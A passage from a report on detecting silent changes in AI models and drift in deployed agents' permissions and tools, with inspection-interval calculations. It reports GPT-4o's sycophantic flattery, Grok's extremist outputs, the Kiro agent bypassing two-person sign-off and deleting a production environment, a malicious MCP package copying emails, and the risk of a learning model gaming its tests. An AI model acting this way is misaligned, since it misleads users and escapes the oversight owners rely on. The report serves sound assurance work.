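The drop in quality may also have been too small for a test to detect reliably. Suppose engineers had given Sonnet 4 a test of 1,000 fresh questions in the worst hour. If it normally got 80% right, and misrouted requests were 10 percentage points more likely to get a wrong answer, the expected score would have fallen by 1.6 points. But two such tests of an unchanged model would typically differ by more than a point anyway. In early August, the expected fall would have been less than a tenth of a point.

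Users noticed the faults first and began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback until late in the month. In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic credits detailed user reports with helping it isolate the faults. It reversed the TPU setting on 2 September, and the compiler-related change on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another. It began deploying the routing fix on 4 September, 30 days after the routing fault appeared, and needed another two weeks to reach every platform.

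Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the live service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code at a time. His criticism is fair in the case of the compiler bug. A test that compared the approximate method with an exact one might have found the bug without measuring Claude's overall quality, if it used the batch sizes at which the bug appeared.

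### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic had a similar problem in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API. The retailer's agent calls a model through the API, so these changes would not have affected it, and a monitor that sent test prompts to the API would not have detected them.

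On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. Its tests had shown that medium effort made the model slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and it announced the change to users through an in-product message. The tests were roughly right, but the company misjudged what users wanted. Most users stayed on medium even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find, and the company restored high as the default on 7 April.

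The second change, on 26 March, had a bug. Anthropic meant to delete the model's earlier reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour, which would make resuming cheaper. Instead, the software kept deleting earlier reasoning at every later turn, so Claude continued working without the record of why it had chosen its approach. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April. When they later gave Claude Opus 4.7 the faulty code and the other code it depended on, it found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

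The third change, on 16 April, added an instruction to the system prompt telling the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and to keep most final answers under 100 words. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. Anthropic then ran a broader set of evaluations, removing the prompt's lines one at a time, and one evaluation showed a 3% drop for two models. It withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

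Anthropic did not say how many people these changes affected. Fortune (2026) reported that before Anthropic explained them, some heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic had been investigating complaints since early March, but the three changes affected different users at different times, so they looked like one vague decline.

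### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and then released five major updates to the model itself in ChatGPT, all under the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that another update, on 24 and 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

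The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not have revealed a problem that depended on the combination.

OpenAI tested the combined model before releasing it. The model did well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, as would be expected of a model that flatters people. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation for sycophancy in its release process, and it trusted the evaluation results and user feedback over the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

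The problem was clear to OpenAI by Sunday 27 April, after it had watched early use and feedback for two days. That night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but the company did not say how many received the update. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle.

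OpenAI took months to find the cause of a slower change in its models. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how successive models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins. After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked for verbal tics. The word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers, but this did not seem alarming. The mentions became more frequent with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI traced them to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about such creatures.

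The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. On average, a Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. Yet training had also spread the habit to responses without the personality. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but it had already begun training GPT-5.5. Staff noticed the habit as soon as they tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and the company added an instruction to suppress it.

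The goblin case shows how a behaviour can build up over several releases without lowering a benchmark score. The goblins were mostly harmless, and anyone tracking version numbers would have known that the model had changed. The check that first measured the behaviour included goblins only because a safety researcher had come across a few and asked for them to be included.

### xAI's changes to Grok's instructions

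xAI's accounts are less detailed. At about 3:15 am Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok's version on X without authorisation, as the company's statement in Neowin (2025) explains. The new text told Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. There were no passed tests to report, because whoever made the change had bypassed the review that xAI required. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI promised to publish its system prompts, tighten the review process and set up a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Its published statements do not seem to say how many users saw the answers or exactly when the repair was complete.

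Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update at about 11 pm on 7 July had accidentally restored old instructions. One told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, which led it to repeat extremists' views. xAI noticed the responses the next morning, removed instructions experimentally to find which ones were responsible, and temporarily disabled Grok. The update had been live for 16 hours. xAI again gave no number of users and, in the quoted explanation, named no tests that the update had passed.

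Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) suggested a somewhat different cause: a system-prompt update from the previous weekend that instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed that instruction on 8 July. xAI could run experiments that reporters could not, but it also had a reason to blame forgotten code rather than a deliberate decision. Both sets of instructions may have contributed.

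Publishing the prompts has made some later changes easier to follow. In mid-July, the software developer Willison (2025) could read xAI's corrections line by line, including a new instruction that Grok's answers should not simply follow the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. But a published prompt is only useful if it contains everything the model receives, and old instructions that enter through other software might not appear in it.

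### How an outsider can detect a silent change

Customers usually cannot inspect a provider's servers or instructions, but they can send the same prompts repeatedly in two periods and compare the answers. They then calculate how likely a difference at least as large as the one they observed would be if both sets came from the same distribution.

The method that Chauvin and colleagues used for their hourly survey of 189 endpoints relies on log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to its candidates for the next token (a word or part of one). With each one-letter prompt, the tester requests a single token of output and the log probabilities of the leading candidates. For each candidate *i*, the tester calculates the average log probability in the first period, *a*ᵢ, and in the second, *b*ᵢ. The test statistic is the average gap across all *n* candidates:

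S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

To judge whether S is too large to be noise, the tester mixes the answers from both periods, splits them at random into two equal groups and calculates S again. The tester repeats this 1,000 times. If only three of the shuffles give a value at least as large as the original, a gap that large would occur about 0.3% of the time if the model had not changed.

Chauvin and colleagues tried the log-probability test on 290 deliberately altered copies of five small open models. They measured how often the test gave a higher score to a comparison between the original and an altered copy than to a comparison of the original with itself. It did so 91.5% of the time, compared with 87.8% for a 100-question algebra test and 67.0% for an earlier statistical method that compares longer answers. Guessing would be right half the time. Checking GPT-4.1 every hour would cost about $0.14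 a year with the log-probability test, $332 with the algebra test and $146 with the earlier method.

For the live survey, the researchers compared each day's 24 answers with the next day's and raised an alarm only if S was at least 1.0 and far above its recent average. They recorded 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year, and probably missed many small ones because the threshold was strict. All but three affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be the most stable because anyone can download their weights. The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no suspected changes, but their combined observation time was only 6.9 years, so the true rate of large changes there could plausibly be as high as 0.4 a year.

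Only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. A provider could also learn to recognise the test prompt and always give it the old answer. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, by a team that includes the same four researchers, avoids the first problem by using only the text of the answers.

Prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the model's first choice can reveal slight changes to the model. A model gives each token a score z and chooses it with a probability proportional to e^(z/T), where T, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, so that each appears half the time, and then a slight change to the model raises one score by 0.05. At a temperature of 1, that token's share rises to about 51%. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to more than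 99%. If one token had led clearly from the start, the same change would have had no visible effect.

The researchers send many short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep the prompts that get more than one answer. They found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and found lasting changes at 8. One of these changes matched a public record from the provider Together AI. On 29 January 2026 it had begun redirecting requests for a small Mistral model to a different model about twice its size, though a customer's settings would still have named the old model.

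Eight changes in 23 days is about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the earlier survey. But the two studies used different endpoints and thresholds, and with only eight events, the true rate could plausibly be from 1 to 5. Even at the low end of this range, a company that relies on several endpoints should expect a change within a year.

These tests work best when a change affects every request. When Anthropic was misrouting 0.8% of requests, a sample of 24 would have had an 82% chance of containing no misrouted requests. *You've Changed* (2025) studied partial changes by gradually replacing one model's texts with another's. Its method measures features of each text and compares the two sets of texts with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. A tester could use similar mixtures to work out how many prompts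 a monitor needs to detect a fault that affects one request in a hundred.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

A statistical test can show that a model's answers have changed but not whether they have become worse. In an early study, *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou ran several benchmarks on different versions of ChatGPT and found large differences. Many readers took these as proof that the model was deteriorating, but critics objected that the researchers had mistaken changed behaviour for lost ability. For instance, a model that starts adding an explanation to its code will fail a test that tries to run the whole answer as a program, even if the code is as good as before.

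The objection limits what readers can conclude about ability from the study, but a change of format still matters to a company whose software expects bare code. The study was also less relevant to silent changes than its reputation suggests because, as Chauvin and colleagues point out, it compared versions that were openly different. Its method needed thousands of queries, which made it too expensive to repeat every hour.

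### What each kind of check could have caught

A configuration check could have caught the May change to Grok almost immediately, because the live prompt no longer matched the one xAI had approved. In most of the other cases, the provider had approved the change but misjudged its effects.

| Change | Time live | Could the provider's configuration check have caught it? | Behavioural test that might have caught it |
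|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 30 days before the first fix | Yes, by comparing each request's length with the type of server | Many repeated prompts on the live service |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers | 8 days | Only if someone already knew the correct setting | A search for out-of-place characters |
| Compiler bug | 10 to 18 days | No | A comparison of the approximate and exact methods |
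| Lower reasoning effort in Claude Code | 34 days | It would show the setting, not users' dislike of it | A trial that asked users about quality as well as speed |
| Claude Code's deleted reasoning | 15 days | No | A long task resumed after an hour's break |
| Word limits in Claude Code | 4 days | It would show the new line, not its effect | A broad set of coding tasks |
| GPT-4o's flattery | About 4 days | It would show a new model, not its manner | Conversations with users who are wrong or upset |
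| Grok's instructions, May | Not stated | Yes | Questions on many subjects |
| Grok's instructions, July | 16 hours | Yes, if it read the full text sent to the model | Replies to extremist posts |

The July change to Grok shows why it matters which text a program checks. A program that read only the approved prompt file might have missed the old instructions, but one that read the complete text just before it reached the model could have found them.

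Configuration checks are much weaker for the customer, because most of these changes would have left the customer's settings as they were. There are exceptions: a Claude Code user could have looked up the reasoning effort, and readers of xAI's published prompts can spot some edits. The retailer could instead run the near-tie test on its model. At the average prices in the researchers' trial, hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year, or more for an expensive model. An alarm could then trigger a new run of the assessor's 400 messages, which is too slow and expensive to repeat every hour.

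The retailer should also test its agent as a whole, including conversations that customers leave and resume, since an API test would miss faults like those in Claude Code. It should keep complaints searchable by date. When complaints surged on 29 August 2025, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's change to its servers, because it had no clear way to match users' reports with its recent changes.

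## How the permissions and connected tools of AI agents change

Testing the model every hour would also miss some of the most important changes to an agent, because an agent can become more powerful while its model and code stay the same. Dutta and Moharir use the term "agentic authority drift" for changes in what a deployed agent is able or permitted to do. These include permission drift and changes to the agent's tools, approval steps and memory.

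### How an agent's authority grows

The retailer's agent could gain authority in at least five ways. The support team could add a tool that changes data or moves money, as it did with refunds. An administrator could give the agent's database login broader permissions. A manager tired of approving $15 refunds could stop requiring approval for small amounts. The vendor of the order-lookup tool could edit the tool's description, which the model reads when deciding how to use it, and cause the agent to include customers' addresses in its requests. And a false note in the agent's memory could lead it to issue refunds without approval, as in the earlier example.

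An ordinary inventory of the agent's software packages might not show any of these changes. The changes can also be more dangerous together than separately. For example, adding a refund tool is fairly safe if a manager approves every refund, and removing the approval step is fairly safe if the agent can only read orders. But an agent that can issue refunds without approval could pay out money because of a stranger's message.

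An agent can also inherit authority from the person it works for. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), which classifies 695 known failures, describes a case from December 2025 in which Amazon's Kiro coding agent took on an AWS engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug. With that access, Kiro bypassed the two-person sign-off that production changes normally need. It deleted and recreated the environment, which took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. A review of Kiro's own settings might have missed this access, because it came from the engineer's role. In 44 of the 695 failures, an agent's authority remained in force after the conditions for granting it had changed. Because the sample includes only known failures, this share does not show how often the problem occurs among agents in general.

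### Comparing two records of the same agent

Dutta and Moharir's inventory, AgentRiskBOM, is meant to make such changes visible before a release. "BOM" stands for bill of materials, a list of a product's components. Software companies already use these lists to find packages with known flaws. AgentRiskBOM also records what the agent may do with its components. Each fact goes in a fixed field, where a company can enter "unknown" or a hash of a prompt it wants to keep secret. A program then compares two versions of the record field by field and labels each difference by type.

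For the retailer's agent, the comparison might look like this:

| Field | Record of 1 March | Record of 1 June | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | A | B | Model changed |
| Tools | Look up orders; open tickets | Look up orders; open tickets; issue refunds | Tool added |
| Most serious side effect | Creates a ticket | Moves money | Risk level raised |
| Database access | Order table | Order table, addresses, payment history | Permission expanded |
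| Hash of the order-lookup tool's description | 7c41 | 7c41 | No change |
| Logging | Every action | Every action | No change |

The retailer could use this comparison to hold the June release until someone has reviewed the first four rows. But the program compares only the records, so if an employee copied the logging entry from March and the refund tool doesn't write to the log, the comparison will still show "no change".

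AgentRiskBOM also calculates a risk score from the agent's autonomy, its riskiest tool, the sensitivity of its data, its exposure to outside systems, its memory and any weaknesses in oversight. When Dutta and Moharir scored their 13 open-source agents with a second formula, the rankings were fairly similar (a correlation of 0.73), but the two formulas gave an agent the same label, such as "Moderate" or "High", only 46% of the time. The score could help a company decide which agents to review first, but it would be a poor way to define a material change, because whether an agent's label changed might depend on the formula.

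### Agents built by ordinary employees

Many agents have no engineers to maintain such a record. *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) describes an agent that legal staff at a major aerospace company built for themselves. When it began to handle sensitive work, someone asked how they would find out if it stopped working correctly and who would be alerted, and nobody knew.

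Levy and Berger list nine kinds of failure. For example, a permission or login token can expire. A tool's schema, the formal description of the data it accepts, can change in a way that makes the agent's requests fail. The documents the agent searches can go out of date, a scheduled run can stop, or the agent's owner can move to another job. In many of these cases the agent loses access or information, whereas authority drift usually concerns what the agent gains. The losses can be hard to notice. If the retailer's agent could no longer reach the current returns policy, it might keep answering fluently from an old copy.

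Their remedy starts with the employee, who describes the agent's task, its sources and what a good answer looks like. An assurance system turns this into a "readiness contract", a short list of conditions that the agent must meet. For an agent that extracts information from technical documents, the contract might require that:

- the documents and search index are reachable
- sample searches return current material
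- each tool returns the expected fields
- the output has the required structure
- the agent has a valid owner and someone to escalate problems to.

The system checks these conditions on a schedule and after relevant changes, then sends any failure to the owner with advice on how to fix it.

The prototype is a customised version of ChatGPT that reads a description of an agent and whatever evidence the user supplies. It can't run on a schedule unless someone connects it to other software. Levy and Berger tested it on six scenarios, including an unavailable source document, a missing output field and an agent with no owner, and it reached the expected decision in all six. It also correctly returned "unknown" when it couldn't verify how current a source was. But Levy and Berger wrote both the scenarios and the expected answers. They acknowledge that they did not estimate detection coverage, false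 positives or recovery time, so a company can't tell how many real failures the prototype would miss or how many false alarms its staff would have to investigate. The model and tools the prototype relies on could also drift, like those it checks.

### How a tool can change after approval

Employees and engineers increasingly connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A tool's developer provides an MCP server, a program that may run on the developer's computers or on the customer's. The server gives the agent's software a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the arguments that the agent fills in. The model reads this list and picks a tool, and the agent's software sends the request to the server. A user typically approves a tool once, but the server can later send a different list,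 even in the middle of a session.

The user may not get another chance to object before a tool runs. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub that use MCP tools and found that only 37.2% had an approval step that could stop a tool from running.

*SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) gives a real example of a tool that gained authority through an update. Desktop Commander lets an agent run commands on a computer. Version 0.1.35 added an argument that lets the agent choose the shell, the program that interprets the commands. A rule that a company wrote to block dangerous commands in one shell might not work in another. The update would have passed an ordinary compatibility test because every old request remained valid.

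Ameur and colleagues compared 604 releases of 39 MCP servers published between January 2025 and September 2026. Of the 580 schema changes that kept all old requests valid, 412 allowed something the previous version had not. Most of the 412 probably mattered little, but the researchers confirmed that at least 76 affected a tool's authority, for example by letting the agent choose where to send data. Two packages produced 62 of the 84 changes flagged by an automatic search for suspicious argument names. The sample consisted of official and popular servers, and the researchers do not present their figures as rates for MCP as a whole.

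Ameur and colleagues also examined eight products that connect to MCP servers or scan them. They found none that asked the user to approve a tool again when its schema changed to allow more, although they couldn't determine how two of the products behaved. One scanner compared only a hash of the tool's description, so it gave no warning when the arguments changed but the description didn't. The retailer should therefore include the schema in its own hashes.

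In the sample, requiring new approval after any change to a tool's definition would have produced 2,004 requests. The researchers' rule, which requires approval only when the new schema might allow something new, would have produced 645. However, this rule ignores edits to tool descriptions, which an attacker could use to give the model new instructions.

Neither policy would detect a change to a tool's code if the tool's definition stayed the same. This seems to be how the package postmark-mcp stole email in September 2025. The package let agents send messages through the email service Postmark, and its publisher had copied it from Postmark's official library. According to Koi Security, which reported the theft, versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked normally, and version 1.0.16 added a line that secretly copied outgoing emails to another address. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17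 September, and SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails* reports that the package had 1,500 weekly downloads. OSV published a public warning, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September, nine days after the release.

An assessor who read the code of version 1.0.15 on 16 September would have found no theft, but the finding could have been out of date the next day. A company that pinned version 1.0.15 would have avoided the malicious update. A careful assessor might also have rejected the package from the start because it was an unofficial copy.

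### Following tools over time

A tool's responses can change even when the deployer keeps its server at the same version. For *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 real MCP servers, kept the servers at the same versions, and repeated the requests eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed their responses by more than their normal variation. Three gave weather information, which ought to change, and one recommended AWS documents. The other three returned different error messages after the researchers reinstalled the same versions, because the servers used a library whose version was not fixed. None of the seven obviously gained authority. The researchers tested only tools that read data, so the study can't show how often tools that send email or issue payments change.

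Larger studies follow the official MCP registry, a public list of servers. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) tracked 19,099 servers over 89 days. On average, 11.9% of the records present at the start of a 30-day period had changed by the end, and 3.3% had a new description. About three quarters of the servers that were observed repeatedly had no changes to their records, while the 5% with the most changes accounted for 61% of the total.

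As with cloud services, this unevenness makes short-term rates misleading. In a typical interval, about 1.47% of the records changed per day. If changes were spread randomly across servers, about 36% of the records would have changed within 30 days (1 − (1 − 0.0147)^30), three times the true figure. Extrapolating from a daily rate in this way could make an agent's assessment seem to go out of date much faster than it does.

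Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, gives a much higher figure, but only for the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. Over a period of up to eleven months, 51.1% of these changed their description, packages or web address between versions. The servers that changed make up about 21% of all 21,643 servers in the registry. Kraishan also found that 370 servers had moved to a different host while keeping their registered name. Most of these moves were surely routine, but the protocol would not notify a customer who had approved the name that data was now going somewhere else.

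Neither registry study could observe what the tools did, because the registry does not store their definitions. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) came closer by examining the published versions of 515 servers. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. The servers vary in age, so these percentages can't be converted to a monthly rate. Liu and colleagues also made realistic changes to 123 servers and found that agents did worse at their tasks. GPT-5.4's performance fell by 13.7%. A change can therefore make an earlier finding about an agent's accuracy unreliable even if it gives the agent no new authority.

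Servers can also disappear quickly. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that 193 of 464 internet-facing MCP servers were unreachable three days after researchers confirmed them. Many may have been temporary servers created for a single job.

### What companies report about their agents

Companies also seem to be deliberately giving agents more authority. About 70% of the 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in a survey published by Illumio, a security company, said they now let AI make decisions and take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier (Zorz, *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, October 2026). The survey covered 10 markets (Lagonsin, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*, 2026).

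While 84% of respondents said they had visibility into how AI systems access data, only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Only about a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do as one of their two main controls on AI. A company without a written list of an agent's permissions has nothing to compare the current ones with when it checks for drift.

An earlier survey supports the same conclusion. Enterprise Management Associates, a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence, which sells protection for AI agents. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that 94% were confident their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% limited agents to that minimum. According to Cequence, the rest relied on standing permissions that they reviewed periodically, rarely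 or never.

Both companies benefit if customers worry about agents' permissions, and neither survey involved inspecting any systems. The 70% figure is still useful evidence that agents' authority is growing, but neither it nor Datadog's figure for manual changes measures the rate of drift.

### Agents that remember and learn

An agent's stored memory changes without anyone making a decision, such as removing an approval step, so there may be no obvious moment to reassess the agent. Suppose a customer lets the retailer's agent charge a saved card for one replacement order in April. If the agent stores this as general permission to use the card, it might charge it again in August, whereas an agent that forgot everything after each conversation would have to ask. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents' memory, found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none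 to revoke them, let them expire or audit whether they were still valid when an agent acted.

The retailer can at least read its agent's memory and delete a bad entry. This would be much harder if the model learned from conversations by changing its own weights. In *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (January 2026), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives the example of a coding assistant that refuses a request from a user who then objects and turns out to have a legitimate reason. After thousands of such conversations, the assistant might refuse less often, even though nobody decided to weaken its safeguards or released a new version. The post described this kind of learning as still some way off for the most capable models.

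The post proposes drift bounds, which would trigger a new evaluation when a model moved too far from its assessed state. It also proposes logging what the model learns, so that investigators can trace a change in its behaviour. By the post's own account, neither idea is fully developed. Frequent testing could also backfire, because a model that learns from every conversation might learn to pass the tests.

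The retailer could avoid this problem by testing a copy of the agent and then deleting it. The copy should include the agent's current memory, since an agent without it would show only how the system behaves before customers have used it. Sending the assessor's 400 messages to this copy would apply the principle of runtime assurance to one kind of attack.

### No measured drift rate for agents

Nobody appears to have measured how quickly the configurations of deployed agents change after an assessment. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) reports drift rates, but it uses "drift" to mean that agents exceed their limits during a task, which can happen even if their permissions haven't changed. The studies of MCP track servers and tools, not the agents that use them.

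Bharti's figures are the best available substitute for one part of the problem. If an agent used five servers chosen at random from the registry, there would be about a 47% chance that at least one server's record would change within 30 days, and a 16% chance that at least one would have a new description. But many of the changes would only be new version numbers. Companies also wouldn't choose their servers at random, and the figures leave out every change that a company makes itself.

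The cloud figures can help predict some of those internal changes. An agent's database access is often an ordinary cloud permission, and engineers have the same reasons to widen it by hand and forget to narrow it again. The frequent lapses among payment-card companies are therefore a good reason to expect agents' credentials to drift within a year. We can infer little from those lapses about tools that an outside vendor controls, memories that build up through use, or approval steps that managers drop as they come to trust an agent. A retailer would therefore have no sound basis for using the payment-card estimate of 6.6 months as the time its agent's assessment stays valid.

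## How often an assessment should be repeated

The retailer can't use a drift rate from payment-card companies, but it still has to decide when its assessor should return. Official guidance doesn't settle this. Rao and colleagues list open questions from participants in the NIST workshops, including how often to re-evaluate a system and whether to do so on a schedule, in response to events, or both. They also cite Berglund, a researcher who asks when developers should stop re-evaluating a model, for example because a more powerful one has come out.

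Engineers have worked on a similar problem for decades. A hospital's standby generator can break without anyone noticing until someone tests it or the power fails. Testing it constantly is expensive, and testing it rarely may leave the hospital with a broken generator for months. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) calls the 1963 solution by Barlow and colleagues the most famous. The basic model assumes that a system fails at a random time, that only an inspection can reveal the failure, and that every inspection is instant and perfect. The owner pays a fixed price for each inspection and a further sum for each day a failure goes unnoticed.

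A material change can count as the failure. The retailer's agent keeps answering customers after one, but it no longer matches its assessment, and nobody knows until the assessor checks.

### How long a system stays in its assessed state

Suppose that material changes arrive at random, at an average rate of λ per day. Every T days an assessor finds any change and immediately deals with it, either by having the retailer reverse it or by examining the changed system and updating the assessment. The chance that no change has arrived t days after an assessment is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the whole interval gives the share of time the system spends in its assessed state, and subtracting that from 1 gives the share of time it spends out of it:

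1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, the result is close to λT/2, because few intervals contain a change and any change comes, on average, halfway through its interval.

Nobody has measured λ for AI agents, so the table below simply assumes one material change every 60 days on average.

| Time between assessments | Share of time out of the assessed state | Days per year |
|---|---|---|
| 365 days | 84% | 305 |
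| 90 days | 48% | 176 |
| 30 days | 21% | 78 |
| 7 days | 5.6% | 20 |
| 3 days | 2.5% | 9 |

At this rate, a yearly assessor would almost never find that the agent still matched the last report. Shortening the interval between assessments from 90 days to 30 would cut undetected drift by 98 days a year, while shortening it from 7 days to 3 would cut only 11.

An assessor can use the same assumption to choose an expiry date for a certificate. With one change every 60 days, the chance that the certificate still describes the agent falls to 50% after 42 days. To keep that chance above 90%, the assessor would have to set the certificate to expire after 6 days. Even if material changes came only once a year on average, it would have to expire after 38 days.

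Verizon's 2020 data on payment-card companies provide a rough measured rate for the formula. If the companies lapsed at the constant rate estimated earlier, and nobody repaired a lapse between yearly assessments, they would have been out of compliance about 43% of the time.

The formula treats changes as independent, but real changes often happen together. The retailer widened its agent's database access because of the refund tool, so an assessor should count those two changes as one event. Counting them separately would make the assessment seem to go out of date faster than it does.

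### Weighing the cost of an assessment against the harm

To choose an interval, the retailer also needs the cost of an assessment, c, and the average harm from a day of undetected drift, h. Its average daily cost is then c/T plus h times the share of time out of the assessed state. With x = λT, this cost is lowest when

1 − e^(−x)(1 + x) = cλ/h

Nakagawa's *Inspection Policies* (2005), a chapter of a maintenance textbook, gives this condition for a system that is restored after each failure and kept running. The textbook version also includes the cost of replacing a broken part, which is set to zero here.

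If an assessment costs $20,000, a day of undetected drift does $2,000 of harm on average, and there is one change every 60 days, then cλ/h is about 0.17 and x is 0.73, so the best interval is about 44 days. The $2,000 could represent a 1-in-500 chance each day of losing $1 million.

A simpler approximation, T = √(2c/λh), gives 35 days, but it is less accurate here because it assumes that x is small. Nakagawa points out that it has the same form as a classic formula for how often a business should reorder stock, with the cost of an inspection in place of the cost of placing an order.

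An interval somewhat longer or shorter than the best one costs little extra.

| Time between assessments | Average daily cost |
|---|---|
| 7 days | $2,969 |
| 30 days | $1,093 |
| 44 days | $1,037 |
| 90 days | $1,186 |
| 365 days | $1,727 |
| Never | $2,000 |

A retailer that repeated the assessment every 90 days would pay only 14% more than the minimum. Weekly assessments at this price would cost more than the harm they were meant to prevent.

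Sometimes assessments cost more than the harm they prevent, however often they are repeated. If the system changes once every 60 days on average, it stays in its assessed state for an average of 60 days, so an assessment can prevent at most 60 days of harm on average. In general, assessments lose money at any interval if cλ is at least as large as h. The $20,000 assessment is therefore worth its cost only if undetected drift does more than $333 of harm a day. For Brundage and colleagues' cheapest audit, at $300,000, the harm would have to exceed $5,000 a day.

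This partly answers Berglund's question about when to stop. If customers move to a newer product and the old one can do little harm, an expensive assessment of it may no longer be worthwhile. But the old product would still drift, and its owner would have to find cheaper checks, make fewer changes, withdraw the product or accept the harm.

Cheaper checks shorten the best interval and lower the total cost. If a program could find and correct the same changes for $50 per run, the best interval would be less than two days and the total cost would fall to about $57 a day. False alarms make each check more expensive. If one run in ten raised a false alarm that took $500 of staff time to investigate, each run would in effect cost $100, and the best interval would be about two and a half days.

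### Faster drift does not always justify more assessments

A company whose systems drift faster should assess them more often, but only up to a point if the assessments are expensive. The next table keeps the assumed $20,000 and $2,000 and varies how often material changes occur.

| Average time between material changes | Best time between assessments |
|---|---|
| 365 days | 93 days |
| 180 days | 68 days |
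| 60 days | 44 days |
| 30 days | 36 days |
| 20 days | 34 days |
| 12 days | 39 days |
| 10 days or less | No interval pays |

As changes become more frequent, each assessment goes out of date sooner and is worth less. At these prices, the best interval never falls much below 34 days. A company that makes a material change every week would do better to spend the money on automated checks or on controlling its changes. Yearly assessment would be best only if changes happened about once every 18 years, or so often that assessments were barely worth their cost.

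The rate λ should include only the changes that nobody reports when they happen. If the retailer's change process caught 80% of material changes and had each one assessed immediately, the remaining changes would come every 300 days on average. The best interval for scheduled assessments would then be about 85 days, although the retailer would also have to pay for the assessments triggered by the changes it caught.

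Drift rates can also vary over time and between parts of a system. Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974) lets the frequency of checks rise and fall with the risk. As Nakagawa describes the method, the best frequency is proportional to the square root of the current failure rate. If the order-lookup tool changes four times as often as the refund tool, and an undetected change in either would do the same harm, the retailer should check the order-lookup tool twice as often.

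The same rule can guide the schedule after a launch. In Nakagawa's example of a part that wears out with age, the first check comes after about 206 units of time, the second about 102 units later, and the third about 85 units after that. A new AI agent may follow the opposite pattern, with engineers making many corrections in its first weeks and few after that. If so, its checks should start close together and then spread out.

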